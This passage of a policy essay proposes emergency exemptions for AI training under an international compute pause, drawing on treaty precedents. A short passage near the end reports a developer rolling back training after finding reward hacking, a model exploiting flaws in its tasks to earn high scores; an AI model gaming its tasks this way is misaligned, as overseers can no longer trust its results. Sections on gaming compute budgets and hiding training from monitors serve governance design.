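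The Korean loan was fast, but the first version failed. Evaluators at the IMF later found that the staff had at first expected foreign banks to renew only 20 percent of their short-term loans to Korea, and extra money from individual governments to fill the gap. When headquarters told the staff, almost at the last minute, that they could not count on that money, they raised the assumed renewal rate to 80 percent, which made the sums balance. The report to the Board gave the financing need as $55 billion in the text and $33 billion in a table, and did not explain the difference. Korea's reserves kept falling, and on 24 December the IMF and the government announced a stronger programme, and foreign banks agreed to maintain their credit lines.

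More time might not have prevented this. The evaluators concluded that the main elements of the second programme became acceptable to other governments only after the first had failed. Still, directors with more than a few days to read the report would have been more likely to notice the two figures.

### Decisions that stand unless stopped

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection. Its 41-member Executive Council has twelve hours to stop it, and can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, this takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead and can last up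 to 84 hours.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, even where the case looked strong. On 14 April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria in response to a chemical attack on the town of Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. Without a known request to judge by, nobody knows whether 41 governments could assess one in half a day, or whether most of them would simply let the deadline pass.

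### Votes without a meeting

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the UN General Assembly from meeting normally. On 27 March the Assembly adopted a temporary procedure for deciding in writing, known as a silence procedure. Its President could send a draft to all 193 members with a deadline of at least 72 hours. If nobody objected, the draft was adopted, and the Assembly would take note of it at its first meeting after the restrictions ended. In early April the members used the procedure to adopt a resolution on the pandemic, while objections blocked a rival Russian text.

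A silence procedure is quick only when every government finds the result acceptable. A single objection blocks the text, and the objecting government may not have to give a reason.

| Form | Case | Time taken | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special session | Methyl bromide, 2004 | About 13 months from the American request; 4 from the failed meeting | More than a third of voting members, though they aimed for consensus |
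| Special session | Bowhead whales, 1977 | About 6 months from the ban; 9 before the quota could bind | More than a quarter of those voting |
| Special session | Bowhead whales, 2002 | About 5 months from the refusal | More than a quarter of those voting |
| Standing council | IMF loan to South Korea, 1997 | 13 days | Directors with half of the votes, which depend on members' financial shares |
| Standing council | IMF loan to Indonesia, 1997 | 28 days | Same as for South Korea |
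| Standing council, unless stopped | Challenge inspection | 12 hours on paper; no known use | Three-quarters of the Council |
| Written procedure | UN General Assembly, 2020 | At least 72 hours from circulation | Any member |

### How quick decisions go wrong

Urgent decisions are often made with incomplete information. The Fund lacked information about Korea partly because the government had not disclosed how few of its reserves it could use. Extra time doesn't always solve the problem. The committee that reviewed methyl bromide requests had about a year, and when it could not verify a government's information, it gave that government the "benefit of the doubt". Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that many delegates disliked this. The Montreal meeting told the committee to keep sorting requests into "recommended", "not recommended" and "unable to assess". Experts reviewing an urgent training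 run would also need an "unable to assess" option, and a rule for what happens when they use it. Otherwise they would come under pressure to make a recommendation despite their doubts.

A hurriedly written text can also lead to disputes about what it permits. In 1978 officials reported that one Alaskan village had exceeded its share of the bowhead quota. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the hunters replied that some of the whales belonged to another subspecies. A developer with permission for 5 × 10^24 FLOP could similarly dispute whether failed starts or later fine-tuning count towards the total. The technical body could prevent most of these disputes by using a standard permit that already defines what counts.

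Many states lack the staff to respond. Only 114 of the Protocol's 186 parties sent delegations to Montreal in 2004, though some of the absentees probably had little at stake. With a 72-hour deadline, a foreign ministry where one official follows a dozen treaties may not read the file in time, and under a silence procedure its failure to answer counts as consent. Few governments employ anyone who could judge a training run from its code. The rest would have to rely on the technical opinion or on a larger ally's advice, so the technical opinion would often decide the vote.

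A small group may end up deciding for everyone. On 26 November 1997, senior G7 finance officials met at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York to discuss Korea. They rejected a bridging loan, a promise of extra money and joint pressure on private banks to keep lending, although each idea had some support among them. Neither Korea nor most of the countries whose directors voted on its IMF loan a week later belonged to the G7. The American government also sent a Treasury official to the Seoul hotel where the IMF's negotiators were staying. A small board can also change its own rules while deciding a case, as the IMF's did for Greece in 2010. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council starts with two members, so a small group would be making the decisions from the beginning.

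Finally, the full meeting may have nothing left to decide. The delegates in Montreal avoided this by granting exemptions for one year, so the next meeting could reduce them. The IMF kept some control over Korea by paying in instalments. Neither method works well for a short training run. The defensive run in the hypothetical case would take about twelve days, and Korea's first review came after fourteen. By the next annual meeting the model would have existed for months, and an order to delete it might miss hidden copies.

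### The hypothetical request

The state under attack wants to start its run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP within days. The whaling rules require 60 days for the agenda alone, about five times the length of the run. The 30-day limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention would still be too long. A special session could decide within a week only if the members kept permanent delegations at the secretariat and the experts had their opinion ready when the session opened.

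A written procedure could just produce a decision within seven days if the secretariat checked the file in one day, the experts took three, and the states had 72 hours to vote. This would work only if nothing went wrong and nobody objected. The applicant might also need the consent of the government it suspects, as with the double approval in Scher and colleagues' draft, and that government would receive its file. The secretariat could give the full file to the experts and a summary to everyone else, but the states would then vote with even less information.

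A standing council is the best candidate for making decisions between annual meetings. If it copied the IMF's targets, it would answer seven or eight days after the staff and the applicant agreed on conditions. In both Asian cases, most of the delay came before that point. The council could save that time by agreeing on standard conditions in advance, such as where the weights may be stored and who may use the model. The experts would also work faster at a cluster that inspectors already knew. Similarly, under IMF rules, a country's record of reporting and cooperation affects how quickly the Fund can act. With those preparations, a council could receive the opinion on the fourth day and vote on the sixth. A small council also has fewer people who could leak the file, though secrecy can still fail, as it did when reporters found the IMF's second-in-command in Seoul during a visit that was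 meant to be secret.

The twelve-hour rule would be the fastest way to approve training, but it would be dangerous. When the OPCW's Council fails to act, inspectors visit a site, and a mistaken visit causes some embarrassment and perhaps exposes a trade secret. If an AI council failed to act on the same terms, the applicant would get a new model that nobody had examined. The rule would be more useful to the other members, who could use it to send inspectors to the applicant's cluster as soon as the request arrived. The inspectors could then report before the council voted.

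## Small emergency allowances and notice after the fact

Even a well-prepared council would need most of a week to vote on the hypothetical request. Some treaties are quicker because they let an official release a small, capped amount without a vote. Others let a state act at once and explain afterwards. Either way, the members accept that some decisions will be wrong and rely on the mistakes being small or correctable.

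### Twenty tonnes without a vote

After developed countries stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the Montreal Protocol still exempted "essential uses" of CFCs, mainly in asthma inhalers. Governments nominated these uses each year, much as they did for methyl bromide. In 1996 the parties adopted UNEP's *Decision VIII/9*, which lets a government with an emergency apply before the next meeting. The Secretariat, after consulting the panel, may then authorise up to 20 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances for an essential use.

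If possible, the Secretariat is to do this by transferring an existing exemption, so that one country gets its gas and the world total stays the same. The parties already had such transfers in mind, since the same decision let New Zealand and Australia make a one-time transfer of inhaler allowances for 1997.

The Secretariat reports each emergency authorisation to the next annual meeting for "review and appropriate action". The decision does not define an emergency, set a deadline for an answer or provide a penalty for a misleading application. It also does not specify whether the 20-tonne limit applies per application, per country or per year. In a later review of the rules, UNEP read the procedure as open to every government that can nominate a use, including those of developing countries.

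A year later, the parties dropped the need for an official's consent to emergency uses of methyl bromide. UNEP's *Decision IX/7* allows a government to use up to 20 tonnes in response to "an emergency event" once it has notified the Secretariat. The Secretariat and the panel then evaluate the use against the criteria for critical uses. According to UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, these include that there is no feasible alternative and that going without the gas would significantly disrupt the market. The next meeting can give guidance on future emergencies and reconsider the 20-tonne figure. If a government explains its use poorly, the parties might tighten the rule for everyone, but the decision sets no penalty for that government.

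Twenty tonnes is about 0.15 percent of the 13,256 tonnes that the parties approved for 2005. If each of the 186 parties at that time had used its allowance once, the total would have been 3,720 tonnes, or 28 percent of that amount. Pest outbreaks are unlikely to strike every country in the same year, but a computer attack that spreads between networks could strike dozens in the same week. An AI allowance would therefore need a limit on the total as well as on each state. Every use under either decision has to go before the next annual meeting, so the meeting papers are the place to look for a count.

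### Five milligrams of saxitoxin

Saxitoxin is a nerve poison that certain algae produce and shellfish accumulate. The US Army once studied it as a weapon, and the Chemical Weapons Convention puts it in Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. When a Schedule 1 chemical is sent from one country to another, both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand. But laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin to calibrate the test that shows whether shellfish are safe to eat.

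OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reports that under the 30-day notice rule, supplies that had arrived within days could take six to eight weeks, and nobody could predict when or where toxic algae would bloom. Thirteen scientists signed a statement that the rule put lives at risk and that transfers of less than 5 milligrams would cover urgent needs.

The members later added an exception, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. For transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, governments may give notice as late as the time of transfer. The exception doesn't cover supplies for research, which the scientists had also wanted. Each government must still list its transfers in a declaration within 90 days after the year ends. National rules can require earlier notice. BIS's *15 C.F.R. Part 710*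 (2006), a regulation from the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, requires companies to give three days' notice of these small shipments, compared with 45 days for other Schedule 1 chemicals.

The 5-milligram cap came from asking users how much they needed. One supplier shipped units of 0.36 milligrams, so the cap allows nearly fourteen units. Five milligrams is within the range of doses that have killed adults, which OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014) gives as 0.5 to 12.4 milligrams. But the harm grows with the quantity, and an army would need vastly more. Someone could try to build up a stock through many small shipments, and the main way to notice would be the yearly declarations from both sender and receiver.

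The OPCW's figures give an upper limit on how often governments use the exception. *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (OPCW, 2019) reports that governments declared six Schedule 1 transfers for 2017, totalling about 299 milligrams. Six shipments within the 5-milligram cap would have totalled at most 30 milligrams, so at least one exceeded the cap, and the exception can have covered at most five. For 2023, OPCW (2025) counted 29 Schedule 1 transfers but did not count saxitoxin separately.

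Both governments had reported 28 of those 29. Reporting is much worse for the less strictly controlled chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3. The two sides' records disagreed on 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare. Some discrepancies have innocent causes, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, but with so many of them, a real diversion would be hard to spot.

### Acting first and explaining later

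The London Convention of 1972, on dumping waste at sea, goes further than the saxitoxin rule by letting states act first and report afterwards. In the text published by NOAA, the US ocean agency, the ordinary ban does not apply when lives or vessels are in danger, provided that dumping appears to be the only way to avert the danger and will very probably do less damage than the alternative. The state must then report it "forthwith" to the responsible international organisation. Nobody has to agree beforehand, which makes sense because a ship in a storm may not have time to ask.

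Article V(2) of the same treaty lets a government issue a special permit to dump normally prohibited waste in an emergency that threatens human health and has no other feasible solution. This is slower, because the government must first consult the organisation and any countries likely to be affected (Bashariyat, *London Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping*). Neither paragraph sets a limit in tonnes.

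The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty requires a study before activities that may damage the environment, but Article 7 of its Annex I lifts this requirement in emergencies involving human life, ships, aircraft, valuable equipment or the environment itself. If the activity would have needed the most thorough kind of study, the government must immediately notify the other parties and the protocol's environmental committee, and fully explain the activity within 90 days.

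Anti-doping rules are harsher on people who act before getting permission. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's standard for therapeutic exemptions, an athlete who needed urgent treatment with a banned drug can apply for permission afterwards. A committee of doctors decides whether the treatment was necessary, whether a reasonable alternative existed and whether the drug did more than return the athlete to normal health. If the committee refuses, a positive test counts as an ordinary doping offence, and the athlete can lose results and face a ban.

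| Rule | Cap | Trigger | Notice | Reviewer | If the explanation is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision VIII/9 | 20 tonnes | Emergency, essential use | Application before use | Secretariat and panel, then the annual meeting | "Appropriate action", undefined |
| Decision IX/7 | 20 tonnes of methyl bromide | "Emergency event" | On notification | Secretariat and panel, then the annual meeting | Guidance for future cases |
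| Saxitoxin rule | 5 mg | Medical or diagnostic purpose | By the time of transfer | OPCW, from declarations | No special penalty |
| London Convention, V(1) | None | Danger to life or vessels | Report "forthwith" | Receiving organisation | No penalty in the article |
| London Convention, V(2) | None | Unacceptable health risk, no other solution | Consultation before the permit | Organisation and affected countries | No penalty in the article |
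| Antarctic protocol, Annex I | None | Danger to life, equipment or environment | Immediate, with explanation in 90 days | All parties and the committee | No penalty in the article |
| Anti-doping exemption | Return to normal health | Urgent treatment | Application after use | Committee of doctors | Ordinary doping offence |

The treaties in the table depend mostly on governments caring what the others think of them. That may be enough for an allowance of 20 tonnes of gas, but an AI agreement would do better to copy sport, where an athlete who takes a drug without permission carries the risk of being wrong. The doctors' test of normal health would also be useful, since it limits a drug's effect instead of its quantity. The equivalent for AI would be to allow a defensive model just capable enough to stop the attack, but, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody can reliably predict a model's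 abilities before training.

### Why FLOP do not add up like tonnes

A cap in tonnes is a rough measure of harm to the ozone layer, because twice as much of a given gas does roughly twice the damage. An official who knows the gas and the tonnage can therefore estimate the harm. But by the Montreal Protocol's ratings, a tonne of halon 2402, used in fire protection, does sixty times as much damage as a tonne of the solvent methyl chloroform, and Decision VIII/9 allows 20 tonnes of either.

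FLOP are a much poorer guide. Nine runs of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would use nearly 10^25 and produce nine models, each well below the size of openly available ones such as gpt-oss-120b. One run of 10^25 would use about the same amount of compute, but its model could probably do things none of the nine could. If it could design a pathogen, it would matter more than any number of smaller models.

Abilities tend to improve gradually with training compute, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the Strict Threshold, should be little more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10^24, just below it. At some point above the threshold, a small increase in compute may matter a great deal, but an official deciding on an urgent request would not know where that point is.

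Emergency models would also accumulate from year to year, because ending the allowance would not remove the ones already trained.

### A shared yearly budget

Members could set aside an emergency budget of 10^25 FLOP a year for runs that the pause forbids, with no state allowed to use more than half. The head of the technical body could release it after consulting experts, as the Montreal Protocol's Secretariat does with its 20-tonne emergency allowance. Unlike the thirty-day power in Scher and colleagues' draft, this budget would not change the thresholds.

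The hypothetical request for 5 × 10^24 FLOP would just fit, and a second request of the same size would use up the year's budget. Using the whole budget would take about 23 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed. The budget is about 2 percent of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra, so it is not enough to train a model of that size.

Runs from scratch that use no more than 10^24 FLOP need only ordinary approval, so the budget would cover at most nine larger runs. The limit for retraining an existing model is ten times lower, so the budget could cover up to 99 runs just above it. Members might worry more about 99 modified versions of capable public models than about two new models, which is a reason to give retraining its own smaller budget.

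The share that one state may take decides who benefits:

| Largest share for one state | Largest run | States that could use a full share |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 |
| One quarter | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 |
| One tenth | 10^24 FLOP | 10 |

If each country could use half of the budget, the United States and China could use it all before a smaller country had an emergency. A one-tenth share would be useless for new models, because it would allow only runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, which need no exemption. A one-quarter share would leave room for more states but would be too small for the hypothetical request. The members could also hold back part of the budget until July, but they might then have to refuse a real emergency request in February while computing went unused.

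The budget's effect would also grow as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor *f* each year, a budget *B* would be equivalent to *B × f^t* after *t* years. At the low estimate of a threefold gain a year, 10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to 9 × 10^25 after two years. To keep the budget's effect constant, the members would have to divide it by three each year, leaving about 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Half of that is below the Strict Threshold, so the budget would no longer allow a new model unless the threshold fell at the same rate. If the restrictions on research worked, the cuts could be much smaller.

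If the pause adopted Montreal's preference for transfers, a state with permission for a medical run that it had not yet started could pass the allowance to the state under attack, and total FLOP would stay the same. The experts would still have to examine the new run as if the FLOP had come from the budget, because a medical model and a model for computer defence carry different risks, whereas a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever uses it.

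### How states could game the budget

An allowance counted by calendar year is the easiest to evade. A state could use one year's allowance of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in late December and the next year's in early January, putting 10^25 FLOP into one model within a few weeks. Counting use over any twelve consecutive months would prevent this.

Two friendly governments could achieve the same result if one trained a model with its half of the budget and gave the checkpoint to the other, which continued training with the remaining half. Each would stay within its share, but the model would have used the entire budget. To prevent this, the technical body would have to keep a running total of all the training each model's weights have received, regardless of whose share was used.

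A running total would also catch a state that starts from existing weights. For example, adding 5 × 10^24 FLOP from the emergency budget to gpt-oss-120b would bring that model's total to about 10^25. Even without an older model, a state could train a new one to just below 10^24 FLOP under ordinary approval and then declare an emergency. The earlier training would add almost a fifth to its half share.

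Any such total would leave out some useful computing. Inference does not count as training, so a state could run a strong model for weeks to write examples and then train the emergency model on them. The emergency model would benefit from far more computing than its own FLOP count included. Inspectors could ask where the data came from and refuse data generated by another model, but this would also block some legitimate defensive work, such as having one model attack a network so that another could learn to defend it.

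A state might also request FLOP just to keep them from a rival. In January, when the budget is full, it loses nothing by claiming half. An unused reservation should therefore lapse after a few days, and the technical body should deduct from the budget the FLOP a run actually used, as measured at the cluster. A government that had used part of the budget on a false emergency could lose its share for several years, though this would hurt only a government that expected to need the budget again.

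### Chips, shutdowns and training runs

Notice after the fact is easiest to justify for an emergency shutdown. If a model starts breaking into outside computers, its operator should switch it off without asking anyone. A mistaken shutdown can do harm, especially if a hospital depends on the model, but the operator can usually restart the system. Inspectors can still examine the chips, logs and weights after a shutdown. Other members need prompt notice mainly so they can look for copies of the model. The agreement should forbid states from switching off the monitoring equipment along with the model. Otherwise, a state could fake an emergency to hide a cluster from inspectors.

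Moving chips is also a reasonable case, within limits, because inspectors can count them afterwards. To guard against diversion, the sending and the receiving site should each report the serial numbers, as both governments do for Schedule 1 chemicals. The Antarctic deadline of 90 days would be far too long. In that time 10,000 H100-equivalents at half speed could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly forty times the Strict Threshold. A safer deadline is shorter than the time the chips would need to reach the threshold:

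deadline < 10^24 FLOP ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 × share of full speed achieved)

At half speed, this gives about 23 days for 1,000 H100-equivalents, a little over two days for 10,000, and less than six hours for 100,000. Operators of the largest clusters would have to report almost as soon as they moved, and inspectors would have to reach the new site just as quickly.

For a training run, notice after the fact comes too late to protect anyone. The hypothetical run would finish in about twelve days, and under an Antarctic-style rule the explanation could arrive eleven weeks later. If the other members found it unconvincing, they could punish the government, but they could not be sure of destroying the weights, whereas sports officials can take back a medal and give it to someone else. Having a powerful model may also make the government harder to punish than it was before.

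Notice at the start of a run would be safer, and it might suit small corrections. If a widely used model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its developer could notify the technical body and immediately begin retraining on a monitored cluster, without waiting for the two written approvals the draft now requires. Inspectors could stop the run at any point. The cap might be perhaps 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take about 17 hours on 1,000 H100-equivalents at half speed. The members could set the real figure as the OPCW's members did for saxitoxin, by asking the people who do the work how little would be enough. The defensive model in the hypothetical case would need more than 160 times that cap, so it would require an official's decision before training began.

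## Provisional authorisation pending full review

A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is too large to proceed on notice alone, and a full review could take a year. A provisional authorisation would let the run begin on partial evidence while reviewers finish the review. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve a medicine conditionally.

The applicant first submits a partial file with whatever evidence it can assemble in a few days. An official or a small council then grants a narrow permission for one project, with conditions and an expiry date, while the full review continues. If the reviewers approve the project, it gets an ordinary exemption. If they refuse, the applicant must undo what it has done, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how much the applicant can undo.

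Even the partial file for a training run would have to be fairly complete, because the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the code and access to the data before a run starts. A state under attack could immediately supply the code, a FLOP estimate and the chips' location, but it might still be collecting records of the attack for the model to learn from. It could hand over those records in batches, as long as inspectors see each batch before the developer trains on it. Independent tests of whether existing models could do the job would wait for the full review.

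### Tariffs that a government can refund

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a member temporarily raise tariffs when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry or threatens to. Normally the government must first complete an investigation in which importers and exporters can give their views. Article 6 of the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards allows a provisional tariff before the investigation ends, but only in critical circumstances, where delay would cause damage that would be difficult to repair. The government must also make a preliminary finding of clear evidence that the imports have caused or threaten to cause serious injury.

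The provisional tariff can last at most 200 days. If the investigation then fails to show that imports caused or threatened serious injury, the government must promptly refund the money. The 200 days also count towards the four years that a safeguard may initially last, so a government does not gain extra time by starting early. An AI agreement could similarly count all FLOP used under provisional approval towards the limit in the final permission.

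The government can refund the money it collected because the customs office knows who paid and how much. But refunds do not compensate a foreign steelmaker that lost a customer during the 200 days, or a builder who paid an importer more for steel.

### Temporary permission under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in policing or in running critical infrastructure, to complete a conformity assessment before they sell the system or put it into service. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority permit a particular system while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission applies only in that country and for a limited period, though the Act does not specify its length.

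The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the applicant can postpone the formal assessment but must still meet those requirements. The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified after an objection, the authority must withdraw it. In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection services may use a system without prior permission and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

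Article 46 has had little practical effect so far because the duties it gives relief from are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The Act's rules on live facial recognition by police already apply. Police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case, Article 5(3) lets them start without permission if they request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all data, results and outputs.

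Deleting the recordings mainly stops the police from using them later. It cannot undo an arrest or make an officer forget who was in the crowd. A model is trained to be used later, so an order to delete it would matter even more, and a state would have far more reason to evade the order.

### Why an expiry date does little

A model remains just as useful after the permission it was trained under expires, whereas ending a tariff stops the harm it was doing each day.

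An expiry date also fails to limit how much training takes place, because that depends on the number of chips. At half of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.28 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. A cluster of 100,000 would perform 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP under a thirty-day permission, which is 128 times the Strict Threshold. If the permission lasted the WTO's 200 days, the cluster could perform about 8.5 × 10^26, more than the 5 × 10^26 estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra. The cluster would finish the hypothetical run in about 28 hours, with nearly 29 days of the thirty-day permission left.

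If reviewers later refuse approval, the other members face a harder task than they did before the run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once someone has trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and governments have to concentrate on inference. Scher and colleagues built their agreement around training partly because controls on inference would be more invasive. Inspectors would have to watch what people do with AI chips everywhere, including in places unconnected to the emergency, so a mistaken approval would burden many people besides the applicant.

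### Starting under the ordinary limit

A smaller cluster would give reviewers more time. About 3,900 H100s at half speed would need 30 days for the hypothetical run and would pass 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, on the sixth day. Until then, the state would have done no more training than ordinary approval allows, so reviewers could study the file before anyone had to decide on an exemption.

Provisional authorisation works only if the rules let a state begin a run it has declared to be larger than the threshold. Scher and colleagues' draft bans any run "exceeding" the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and requires the state to estimate the total FLOP before starting. It leaves unclear whether a run declared at 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal from the start or only once it passed 10^24. Inspectors who took the stricter view would refuse the run, which would tempt applicants to declare just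 under 10^24 and ask for more later. Negotiators could avoid this by adding a sentence that lets a run declared as larger proceed to 10^24 FLOP, where it must stop unless the council releases more.

Both inspectors would still have to agree before training began, but they would not need to believe in the emergency, because they would be approving only an amount of training that the agreement already permits. If the council refused on day six, the state would have a model within the ordinary limit, though probably a poor one. Developers choose a model's size to suit the computing they plan to use, so a model designed for 5 × 10^24 FLOP and stopped at a fifth of that would tend to perform worse than one designed for 10^24 FLOP from the start. A state would therefore gain little by inventing an emergency to get the first six days.

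The six-day estimate depends on the number format the chips use. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second in FP8 as in FP16, the more precise format used for the H100-equivalent. The draft counts FP16-equivalent operations or total operations, whichever is higher, so training entirely in FP8 could reach the limit in three days. The council should therefore set the limit in FLOP and treat the number of days as an estimate.

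### Releasing the rest in stages

Above 10^24 FLOP, the council could authorise the remaining training in stages, stopping the run after each one until testers had examined the latest checkpoint. Since abilities tend to grow with each multiplication of training compute, each stage should be larger than the last. Four stages, each increasing total compute by about 50%, would take the run from 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the schedule for 3,900 H100s at half speed.

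| Stage | Total FLOP at its end | Days of training | Share of the run complete before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | 10^24 | 6 | None |
| First release | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3 | 20% |
| Second release | 2.25 × 10^24 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Third release | 3.4 × 10^24 | About 7 | 45% |
| Fourth release | 5 × 10^24 | About 10 | 68% |

Under the draft, a run continues unless the technical body orders a pause. With staged release, the run stops by default, so the applicant would be delayed if a tester fell ill or the council could not agree.

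The testers would look for abilities that go well beyond the stated purpose. A model for defending networks will be able to find weaknesses in software, so they would check whether it can also break into a well-protected network without help, or assist with a biological weapon. They would have to briefly fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, because a model partway through pre-training often follows instructions badly and may look weaker than it is. That fine-tuning should count towards the FLOP limit.

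Passing the tests would not prove the model safe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects such tests as the main trigger for a pause because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of. It proposes limiting computing and using tests to help decide where to set the limit. Good results in an emergency run should therefore let it continue up to the declared computing total, but never beyond it.

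The council needs a rule for what happens when a model fails. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for AI companies, would have all leading developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. They would resume only after those abilities had been analysed and adequate precautions were in place. The same rule could apply to a single emergency run, which could not continue to its remaining stages until the analysis was complete, however urgent the request.

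### How many chips to allow

If the cluster stood idle for two days while reviewers made each of the four decisions, the run would take 38 days on 3,900 chips, about 20 days on 10,000, and a little over nine days on 100,000, eight of them spent waiting. A state under attack would want the largest cluster it could get.

The other members would want a smaller emergency cluster, because the state might ignore an order to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this danger for a pause between two leading powers. The agreement can hold only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that time shrinks as computing power grows during the pause, even if neither side cheats. An emergency cluster shortens that time further, because it gives one state a working site and a partly trained model.

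Suppose a state finishes the permitted 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then openly continues to ten times that amount. On 3,900 H100s at half speed, this would take another 270 days, which leaves time for sanctions or negotiation. It would take about 105 days with 10,000 chips and ten and a half with 100,000. Ten thousand chips looks like a reasonable upper limit for a run of this size, though a state with other clusters nearby could connect them once it decided to break the rules. If the limit rose every year with the world's stock of chips, members would have less time to react each year.

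The waiting periods also need checking, since a dishonest operator could use them to keep training. Testing a model means running it, which is inference, and inspectors would have to distinguish that from training. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three methods, at least one of which its author would need before trusting such a check. Monitors could account for more than 95 percent of the computation through proofs of work or memory, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the capacity for hidden communication. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

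It would be safer to switch off most of the cluster during a review and run the tests on a few chips. Where monitoring cannot give enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback is to switch the hardware off and check continuously that it stays off.

### Pressure to finish

About two-thirds of the training is complete when the council considers the fourth release. If the attack is still going on, the applicant will say that its model is ten days from completion. Council members who approved three releases would have to explain why they were refusing the fourth, which adds only about half as much again. The four releases together multiply the total by five, though each one looks modest.

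A developer can undo part of a training run while it is still under way, at least when it wants to. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks. In April it also froze its reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic disclosed neither step at the time, so outsiders could not have checked whether it had rolled back far enough.

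The council could reduce the pressure by writing down, before training starts, which test results will stop the run. It could also ask a different group of examiners to recommend each release, so that none of them has an earlier decision to defend. The most useful measure may be to let a state that is refused keep working, under the same restrictions, with the last checkpoint that passed. A state that could still use a model trained with 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP would have less reason to fight for the final stage.

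### Who holds the weights

Scher and colleagues' draft gives the technical body checkpoints on request, including the final model, but lets the state keep the weights. An emergency permission should require joint custody, so that no single party can open the weights. The cluster would encrypt each checkpoint when saving it. The state, the technical body and a third government would each hold part of the key, and any two parts would unlock the file. If the applicant suspected the United States or China of the attack, the third part could go to a government it trusted.

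Encryption protects the saved copies, but the chips must decrypt the weights in order to train, and whoever controls the machines could try to copy them then. Inspectors could slow the copying by limiting the bandwidth of the cluster's external connection. One terabyte, the size given earlier for the largest openly available models, takes a little over five minutes to send at 25 gigabits a second. At 100 kilobits a second, which is enough for text logs, it would take about two and a half years, so a month of undetected copying would extract about 3 percent of the weights.

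Someone could still carry a disk out of the facility. The draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices but has no such rule for the operator's staff. An emergency permission could extend the ban to everyone who enters. Enforcement would still depend on the state, whose police control the site and could expel the inspectors. Training in a third country would remove this risk, but a government under attack may be reluctant to send records of its damaged networks abroad.

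The safest condition would bar any use of the model until the full review confirms the permission, but that would make a defensive model useless to a state whose networks are already failing. A compromise would let the model work inside the monitored site, where it could search copies of the state's software for weaknesses and write corrections. Engineers would check the corrections before sending them out, and the weights would stay on site. This would help against attacks that exploit software flaws, but it would be too slow for a defender who had to respond to an intruder within seconds. A state in that position would need the council to decide separately on use of the model.

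### What a refusal could undo

If the full review ends in refusal, the state must delete the model. The order should cover the final weights, every checkpoint, every fine-tuned copy and any smaller model trained on the emergency model's outputs. California's SB 1047, a bill that did not become law, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". *The Law of Stop* gives the bill's definition, which covered a model, its training and all derivatives that the developer controlled. The limit to what the developer controlled is necessary, since no developer can delete a copy it does not have, but it leaves out the stolen or secretly transferred copies that other states would fear most.

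The inspectors could watch the operator erase the cluster's storage, then destroy their own parts of the key. This would make the encrypted copies useless unless either of the other holders had secretly kept its part. The inspectors could not rule out other copies, however. Under the draft, a state may destroy unwanted chips only under oversight and must send the technical body a certificate of destruction. A certificate for weights would give less assurance, because it could cover only the copies the inspectors knew about.

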